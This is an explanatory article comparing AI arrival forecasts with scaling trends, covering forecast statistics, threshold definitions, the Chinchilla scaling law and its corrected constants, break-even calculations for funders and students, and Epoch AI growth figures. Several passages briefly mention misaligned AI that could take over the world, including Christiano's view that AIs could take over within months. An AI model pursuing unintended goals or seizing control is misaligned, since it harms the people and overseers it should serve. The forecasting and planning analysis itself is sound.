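# Acting under uncertain AI timelines: arrival forecasts and scaling trends compared

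## Arrival forecasts and scaling trends

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as doing all of a software company's programming or doubling the pace of technological progress. A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance of arrival in each year over the coming decades. Researchers, funders, companies and governments consult timelines because many of the ways they might prepare are slow. Passing a law or training a specialist takes years, and a plan that takes effect only after AI reaches the stated level may be of little use.

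Planning can also start from a scaling trend, the measured growth in the computing power and data that go into AI systems and in the abilities that come with them. A ministry that plans this way prepares for what the next systems will probably be able to do, without assuming a year in which AI will transform the world. The two approaches overlap, because most carefully modelled arrival forecasts start from a trend and add assumptions to turn it into a date.

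### Mode, median and interval

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full forecast distributions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines one of them, which forecast the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance of arrival, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one.

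All these numbers describe the same opinion. They differ so much because arrival cannot come before today but obstacles could delay it for decades, so the distribution rises quickly and then falls slowly, forming a long right tail. The tail makes the median later than the mode and moves the late end of the interval much further. It affects the average most, since a 2% chance of a 200-year wait adds four years to it.

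In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal forecast with a new median forecast and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, but the headlines combined that real shift with the difference between the two statistics.

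A single year is also a poor basis for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On those numbers, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Ord would rather tell a policymaker that such AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now than say "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. He calls a distribution that gives real weight to both early and late arrival a "broad timeline".

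### Timelines to what?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the threshold it refers to. In the forum post *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) remarks that sophisticated people in the field like to answer any talk of timelines by asking the question in its title.

The narrowest threshold in common use is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project considers it reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly places the superhuman AI researcher roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's threshold, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

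Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. On Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, AGI must include general robotic skills. Benjamin Todd points out in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a system could meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI is a commercial product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical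 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Assuming there is general agreement this century that such a system exists, the experts' median forecast for when that will happen is 2050.

Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effects. Holden Karnofsky's original definition, from 2016, required AI to cause a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Ord's definition requires AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend.

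Forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply, was 2116, 69 years later. Todd finds the gap hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may picture people staying on as priests even when machines could do everything, or they may not have thought hard about the questions.

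Forecasters also date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI will not necessarily follow the same timetable, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

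Some conditions also get lost when people repeat a forecast. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow development can accept the group's entire model and still predict a later year.

Some disagreements, though, are about more than wording. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

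### Compute, data and model size

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. During training, software runs a vast number of examples, the training data, through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce its mistakes. A language model trains mainly on text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next.

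Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The similar term FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

People in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the quantities grow so fast. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

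Pre-training, the first stage of developing a model, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and gives the model its broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Running the finished system also takes compute, especially when it works through intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute. Pre-training compute is therefore a less complete measure of what drives capability than it once was.

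A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how accurately each predicts text that was not in its training data, and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to estimate the error of a much larger model before training it. Error falls predictably, but each further tenfold increase in the inputs reduces it by less than the one before. The curve usually measures only error at predicting text, so it can't by itself show whether a model with a given error can run a laboratory or replace a programmer.

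### From inputs to a date

Money pays for chips, which run for months to supply compute. Compute, data and better algorithms produce a model with lower error, which leads to higher test scores and, less consistently, to an ability to do useful work. Firms and governments then use that ability, which changes employment, science or security. To forecast a date, the forecaster has to choose which of these steps counts as arrival, then judge how much of some measured quantity it takes to get there.

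Outsiders can estimate compute from chips and data centres, but test scores are a less reliable guide to usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate how well a system handles real work. It is harder still to judge how much capability is enough, because nobody has yet seen the threshold crossed. Some forecasters use the human brain as a benchmark, estimating its computing capacity and asking when AI developers will have enough compute to match it.

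A more recent measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe how an impressive new model led Kokotajlo to lower the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate. He put the doubling time at four months. A threefold increase takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a constant pace the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by a little over six months. He had other reasons to revise his forecast, but this part of the shift doesn't depend on any change in the measured trend.

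By August the AI Futures Project thought that extrapolating time horizons had huge weaknesses, including that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Its forecasters now also extrapolate AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer uplift, partly because they think the level required for an automated coder is less uncertain. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people supplied the assumptions for each method.

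A planner who uses scaling trends does not need to decide how much capability would make AI transformative. She must still assume that the trends will continue and decide which new abilities would call for action.

### How long timelines became short

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, opens her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* by recalling a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation should start at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years, and wanted attention on present harms such as bias and surveillance. By 2025, forecasts ranged from about three years among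 industry leaders to about twenty among traditional sceptics, so the timelines now called long were similar to those once called short. One reader objected that this was true only of tech circles, citing a room of computational physicists who had laughed when asked whether an AI could soon do their jobs.

Metaculus forecasts for AGI also shortened. 80,000 Hours reports that the average estimate fell from 50 years away to five over four years, before rising slightly. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than their forecast from a year earlier.

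Forecast dates have since moved earlier again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people outside the leadership of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anyone who had built a plan around the August date had to reconsider it within three months. But the pace of progress had changed too, so a planner who followed only the trend would also have had to revise their plan.

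### Four decision-makers

People differ in their aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk, as Sarma and colleagues stress, so two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably choose to act differently.

A researcher choosing a project might pick work that could be useful within a year, or she might do foundational research or start a new field, which may take five years or more to produce large benefits. Her main worry is finishing too late, but if AI takes decades to arrive, she may regret having spent her career on quick results.

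A student considering a degree faces a similar trade-off with firmer numbers. In tlevin's deliberately simplified example, a master's in public policy would take from January 2027 to December 2028 and make the student 40% more effective in each later year of work. If the student's median forecast for transformative AI is the end of 2033 and he treats it as a deadline, he has seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree, so the options tie. They tie only because he treats the median as a deadline, when by definition there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then.

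A funder has more flexibility than either of them because she can back many projects at once. She can aim some grants at early arrival and others at late arrival, but she has to get the mix right. Ord's advice on the makeup of the whole portfolio is aimed particularly at funders, career advisers and people who build movements.

A government agency can spread its efforts too, but its laws, budgets and procedures are slow to start and hard to reverse. Acting early may impose rules that do nothing or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The part of the chain an agency should watch depends on its job. A security agency has to track capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before any product with that ability is sold. A labour ministry can track economic effects, which give it more time to observe and adjust.

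## Testing whether the date changes the decision

Before a funder spends months trying to narrow a broad timeline, she should check whether any forecast she might plausibly end up with would change what she funds. To do this, she needs rough estimates of how much good each option would do if AI arrives early and if it arrives late, and a little algebra.

### The break-even probability

Suppose she can afford only one of two projects. Project A is quick and does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives early, but only 2 if it arrives late. Project B builds up slowly and does 4 units if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. If p is the probability of early arrival, A does 10p + 2(1 − p) units of good on average, which simplifies to 2 + 8p. B does 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p. The projects tie when 2 + 8p = 6 − 2p, so the break-even probability is 40%.

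| Chance of early arrival | Project A | Project B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 5.8 | B |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.4 | B |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.2 | Tie |
| 60% | 6.8 | 4.8 | A |

If her forecast of early arrival rises from 10% to 30%, she may well be alarmed, but she should still fund B.

She can get the same 40% more quickly from the differences between the options. A is better by 6 units if AI arrives early, and B is better by 4 if it arrives late, which gives 4 ÷ (4 + 6). Only the ratio of the two advantages matters, so she doesn't need an exact scale for measuring good. She does need to allow for leverage, meaning that the same effort may achieve more in one future than in the other. A government that cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average may prefer to compare its options by regret.

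"Early" has to mean too early for the slow option to produce its benefits, so the cut-off year depends on the decision. The cut-off may also come before AI reaches any particular level of ability. tlevin proposes that timelines should, by default, run to when people will make the most important decisions about AI. If governments settle the main rules in 2028 and transformative AI arrives in 2030, a policy project that finishes in 2029 is too late to influence those decisions.

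The break-even probability can be very low. If a preparation does 19 units more good than doing nothing when AI arrives early, and wastes 1 unit when it arrives late, it is worth making whenever the chance of early arrival is above 5%. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* reasons this way in defending the attention to AI among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. Of the experts cited in that discussion, 76% thought it unlikely that current methods would lead to AGI. Most of them could still put the chance above 10%, which the commenter considers more than enough to justify the work, though the survey result would matter to someone whose threshold was 50%.

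Two forecasters can also disagree about the odds but agree about what to do. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI would set off a long feedback loop in AI research, packing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Those numbers fall on opposite sides of the threshold for the funder's two projects. But both men thought society needs a workable plan for such an event, because making one takes little effort compared with the harm of having none. They disagreed about a pause in AI development, which Erdil thinks would come too early now. If the danger is distant, a pause does far more harm than a plan, so its break-even probability is higher. The odds may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two also differ on how well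 powerful AIs would treat people.

### What a better forecast is worth

At a 20% chance of early arrival, the funder chooses B and expects 5.6 units of good. If she could learn for certain when AI will arrive, she would choose A in the early case and B in the late one, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 units. Certainty is therefore worth 1.2 units to her, and no forecasting study can be worth more than that. The value of certainty is highest, at 2.4 units, when her forecast is exactly at the break-even point.

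Real studies don't provide certainty. Suppose a study is equally likely to lower her estimate to 10% or raise it to 30%. She would fund B either way, so even excellent research would be worth nothing for this decision. Suppose another study has an 80% chance of lowering her estimate to 10% and a 20% chance of raising it to 60%. The possible results have to average out at her current 20%, because if she expected the study to raise her estimate overall, she should have raised it already. At 60%, switching from B to A gains 2 units, so a 20% chance of that gain makes the study worth 0.4 units. If the study's cost plus any harm from the delay exceeds that, she should skip it and fund B now.

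The estimates of good are uncertain too, and she may learn more by improving those. If B would do only 3 units of good when AI arrives late, its late advantage shrinks from 4 units to 1 and the break-even probability falls to about 14%. A 10% forecast and a 30% forecast would then lead to different decisions. She could refine her estimate for B by talking to people who have run similar projects, which is probably easier than forecasting when AI will transform the world.

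### The case for ignoring the date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that people worried about AI spend far too much time on timelines. She thought the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, so it was time to work on solutions. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, until it is safe to continue. She argued that if someone's plans change with every new forecast, those plans are probably too fragile, and that people should choose plans that work on a wide range of timelines. She accepted that a careful estimate could still help people plan their own work and persuade others.

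Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They were treating the median forecast as a deadline and counting only the finished result. For example, suppose a campaign does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth. If AI arrives after three years, the campaign has still done 6 units. An organiser who quits at the start, searches for four months and finds work that does 1.5 units a year will have done only 4 by then. This comparison assumes that the campaign does good as it goes along, which may be true of a protest movement but isn't true of a law that takes four years to pass.

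Another argument for ignoring the date assumes only that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will arrive within the decision-maker's lifetime. If nobody knows how to build it safely and people can start working on that today, it hardly matters whether it comes in 5 years or 20. One essayist found that this argument persuaded people who dismissed any specific short forecast, but conceded to a reader that it was only a first approximation and that timing matters a lot for most technical work. The argument can help someone decide whether to work on AI at all, a choice with a low break-even probability if the danger is grave. It can't help them choose between projects A and B, since both assume that AI will arrive.

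Elmore's advice to look for something robust is relevant to that choice. Suppose the funder finds a third project, C, that does 6 units of good if AI arrives early and 5.5 if it arrives late. C is the best of the three whenever the chance of early arrival is between 20% and about 47%. At 40%, C does 5.7 units of good on average, half a unit more than either A or B, and having it as an option cuts the value of knowing the date for certain from 2.4 units to 1.9. A robust option therefore makes forecasts less important, but it would make them irrelevant only if it were the best choice in both futures.

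A pause may not meet that standard. One reader asked Elmore whether campaigning for it too early could waste the chance of agreement when it would do most good. She replied that trying to time a pause is overcomplicated, and that people need time to get used to the idea before a crisis makes it urgent. Another reply supported her with an example from political science, where presidents tend to gain influence when they get laws passed. If that pattern holds for AI campaigners, starting early is right on almost any timeline. But others object to a pause at any date, so the case for one still depends on a contested judgement about what is good. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably scare off the investment AI needs.

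The date also affects how to campaign. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development. He concludes that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to align its AI, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. That leaves little time to build a mass movement. He recommends pressing AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. He favors lobbying the federal government only if a much worse AI incident occurs in the next six months. Jurkovic and Elmore both want a pause, but a supporter who trusted Jurkovic's forecast would spend the next year quite differently from one who ignored it.

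### What the date still decides

Several replies to Elmore gave examples of decisions that depend on timing. One was about people who want to specialise in influencing one of the American political parties. A Republican holds the presidency until January 2029, and the reply gives Democrats about an even chance of holding it after that. If p is now the probability that the crucial decisions come before then, the chance that a Republican president makes them is p + (1 − p)/2. Ord calculates from Kokotajlo's distribution a 28% chance of arrival during the current term. If the crucial decisions come at arrival, the chance that a Republican president makes them is 64%. Someone equally good at working with either party should therefore choose Republicans whatever the forecast. But for someone twice as effective among Democrats, the two choices are equally good when p is one third. She should work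 with Democrats at 28% and switch to Republicans if her forecast rises to 60%.

Another reply asked whether decisions will come so soon that someone in graduate school would miss them, and whether the people in charge will remember anything said in 2025. If they won't, public campaigning in 2025 was worth less compared with research or training. Safety research on current models may also be of little use if the most transformative models work very differently.

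None of this requires a very precise forecast. One commenter thought that the difference between 2, 5, 20 and many more years affects decisions, but finer distinctions often don't. Another pointed out that a government facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years to prepare or seven, though the politics might differ. A shift of a few months in a forecast matters mostly to people whose plans are already close to break-even, or who need to finish something by a fixed date.

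The date matters most for the slowest plans. Some people propose selecting embryos or editing genes to create smarter humans, who they hope could solve AI safety problems that current researchers can't. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If AGI comes within 15 years, the plan fails. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance of arrival after 2050 was only a little over 10%. If the plan helps only in that case, someone who accepts the forecast should choose it over a project that works equally well at any date only if it would do nearly ten times as much good when it works.

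*FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* makes the opposite case. It disputes confident short timelines, such as an 80% chance of AGI within 15 years, arguing that nobody has clearly shown that researchers have found what general intelligence requires. It adds that, even if most people are right to expect AGI soon, their shared belief leaves slow projects with too little money overall. When every funder picks whatever looks best on the same forecast, a project that needs 30 years to produce results can end up with nothing, even if the funders together would want to give it a tenth of their money.

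### Growth that has already happened

Some planners would rather start from the trend because they can check much of it now, whereas nobody can check an arrival date until AI arrives. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives an early example of this kind of planning. The company's founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently more capable, and that the compute going into the largest models was growing tenfold a year. In 2019 some of them worked out scaling laws, which convinced many of them that AI would probably improve very fast. They saw possible obstacles, including logical reasoning and long-term memory, but by 2023 AI systems had overcome several of these, including logical reasoning.

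Using past growth to plan means extending it into the future, which is also a forecast. Even estimates of past growth can change. When Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecast in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He did so partly because METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had released a new version of its time-horizon data, in which the same trend looked steeper. Over six months, the two estimates imply growth of about 2.1 times and 2.8 times, a difference most plans could accommodate. Over two years, they imply about 21 times and 64 times.

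wolajacy argues that AI progress looks exponential because investment keeps rising, and that the pattern disappears after adjusting for the money spent. If investors lost confidence, only the slower long-run improvement in computer chips would remain. So a planner can rely on the trend with some confidence for the next few months, but relying on it for several years requires assumptions about investors, chips and research that are as open to dispute as an arrival date.

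### The kind of system to prepare for

A trend also gives some idea of what future AI will be like. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people should prepare for "prosaic AGI", which could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by giving existing learning methods more compute and data. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of this. He expected that, if it happened, researchers would learn little along the way that made such AI easier to align, so they might as well start working on alignment at once.

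Christiano put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting until the AI's design was known, as some people preferred. Suppose that every possible design needs a completely different solution, and that the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one. Work on that design today has a 25% chance of being useful, so knowing the right design in advance would make each hour of work at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different designs share many of the same problems.

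Ten years later, the most advanced systems are indeed much larger versions of the neural networks researchers were already training. Christiano was less accurate about how they would be trained. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. Instead, developers first trained models to predict text and added reinforcement learning afterwards. Anyone who had followed his advice would have been working on roughly the right kind of system, though they would have needed to change some of the details.

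Anthropic concludes from scaling trends that safety researchers need access to the largest models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It also expects larger models to differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, which limits how much anyone can learn about them from the trend. It therefore spreads its research across cases in which AI is easy, hard or impossible to make safe, and these cases don't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that safety research requires building advanced models. It has also acknowledged that its picture of rapid progress might be wrong and that working on AI might have biased its views.

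Both arguments depend on a date. Anthropic thought that effects on the scale of the industrial revolution might begin within a decade. Christiano saw a significant chance that AI would reach roughly human level in 10 to 20 years if known methods were enough. He guessed that an hour of alignment research would be worth about ten times as much if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. Since 2016, his estimate of the time left has changed far more than the kind of system he worries about. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

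### Effects before the final threshold

People who plan around one arrival date may also miss what happens before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't leave every problem for an aligned superintelligence to solve, because some problems will arise too early and some opportunities to deal with them will close too early. Anthropic likewise warned that rapid progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries, which could make it harder to develop AI carefully. A labour ministry that waits for AI to match top experts at everything could end up acting after many people have already lost their jobs.

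But the ministry can't infer from growth in compute when that will happen. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She asks readers to imagine that, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" and someone who answers "fifty" can agree about the trend in compute and the date of AGI while expecting very different worlds in 2030.

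The labour ministry could track hiring in the occupations where AI is improving fastest and decide in advance which results would trigger help for workers. It could do this without an arrival date, but it would need better evidence than a graph of compute.

### How fast preparations go out of date

The pace of improvement also determines how long a preparation stays useful. Suppose a regulator builds a safety test whose hardest tasks take a human expert 16 hours, at a time when the best AI succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. After three doublings, AI will succeed on half of the hardest tasks, and the regulator will need a harder test. That takes a year if time horizons double every 4 months and 16.5 months if they double every 5.5. The regulator can budget for a replacement without forecasting when AI will become transformative.

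Anthropic works in a similar way. It says that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and treats its research plans as short-term bets that it is prepared to change. Changing plans is easy enough for a research group, but harder for a student who has started a degree or a ministry that must finish a programme before it sees any benefit. The trend also becomes less helpful to them the further ahead they look. If time horizons doubled every 4 months, they would grow about 33,000-fold in five years, from two hours to more than 30 years of full-time work. Nobody knows what an AI like that could do, or whether the measure would still be meaningful.

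A student considering a five-year PhD needs to estimate the chance that transformative AI will arrive before she finishes. Suppose the PhD is worth nothing if it does and 10 units if it doesn't, while a job she could take now is worth 4 units if it does and 6 if it doesn't. She should take the job if she puts the chance of early arrival above 50%. Elmore has met people who thought short timelines obviously ruled out a PhD, but points out that doctoral students often have flexible hours and some authority, and can organise other students. If these advantages add 2 units to the PhD's value in both cases, the break-even probability rises to 75%.

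## Measuring the growth of compute, data, model size and capability

A regulator budgeting for new safety tests and a student considering a PhD both need a growth rate for AI, and there are several to choose from. Some describe growth in the compute, data and parameters that go into a model, while others describe growth in what the finished model can do.

### The 2022 scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

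L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error at predicting text. N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model being too small, and the third is the extra error from too little data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

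Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

On a fixed compute budget, a bigger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to find the best balance between model size and data, and concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on most tests. Gopher had four times as many parameters and a similar compute budget, but was trained on about a fifth as much data.

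The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the constants did not fit the data. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
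| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give an optimum of roughly 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, far from the actual model. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to it.

### What ten times the compute buys

Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with ten times as much compute would use it best by increasing parameters and data by about the same factor, the square root of ten (about 3.2), because the corrected exponents are almost equal.

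| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Error that more scale could remove | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| Total predicted error (L) | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that scale can still remove, but lowers the total loss, L, by less than 3%. L is on a logarithmic scale, and e^−L is the probability that the model typically assigns to the token that comes next. Ten times the compute raises this probability from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

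The choice of constants also affects the predicted fall between the first two models in the table. It is 0.072 with the original constants, over a third more than the 0.053 with the corrected ones.

An improvement of less than one percentage point can matter, because small gains in prediction have accompanied large gains in ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 could complete programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person four minutes. Much of the difference came from training bigger models on more text.

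### Why model size is now a poor guide

The formula covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when a model is in use take a large and growing share of developers' compute, and N and D include neither. So two models with the same number of parameters and training text can differ greatly in ability, and the same model can do much better on a hard problem with more time.

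Parameter counts were becoming less informative. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the lowest error from a training budget, and ignored the cost of running the model afterwards, which a company with millions of users can't do. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of April 2024, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Meta wasted compute by the 2022 formula, but the model has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters and so costs about a ninth as much to run.

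Many developers also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would overestimate the compute 18-fold.

Outsiders mostly don't know how many parameters the most capable models have or how much data they were trained on. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the details of its training data in 2023, and its main competitors have been similarly secretive. Developers of downloadable models reveal the parameter count and often the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, has growth rates for compute, chips and capability but none for data or parameters. If developers still divided compute between parameters and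 data as Chinchilla's did, fivefold annual growth in compute would mean that each grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. That estimate is only calculated from an old formula, and the Llama and DeepSeek examples are good reasons to doubt it.

### Epoch AI's growth figures

Compute is easier to estimate from outside, and Epoch AI tracks it from several directions.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
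|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

The rows are a rough check on one another. If compute grows fivefold while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, spending has to grow about 3.4 times, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips.

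The chip figure measures how fast quarterly sales are growing. If it fell to 1, sales would be flat, but the world's stock of AI chips would still rise by the same amount every quarter. Sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute is growing twice as fast as chip sales. Developers can sustain this by giving their largest training runs more time or a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

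To track ability, Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests. But the score is hard to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and nobody can say what a model with ten more points will be able to do.

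The index is more useful for comparing rates of progress. Since the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This comparison is between two kinds of model as well as two periods.

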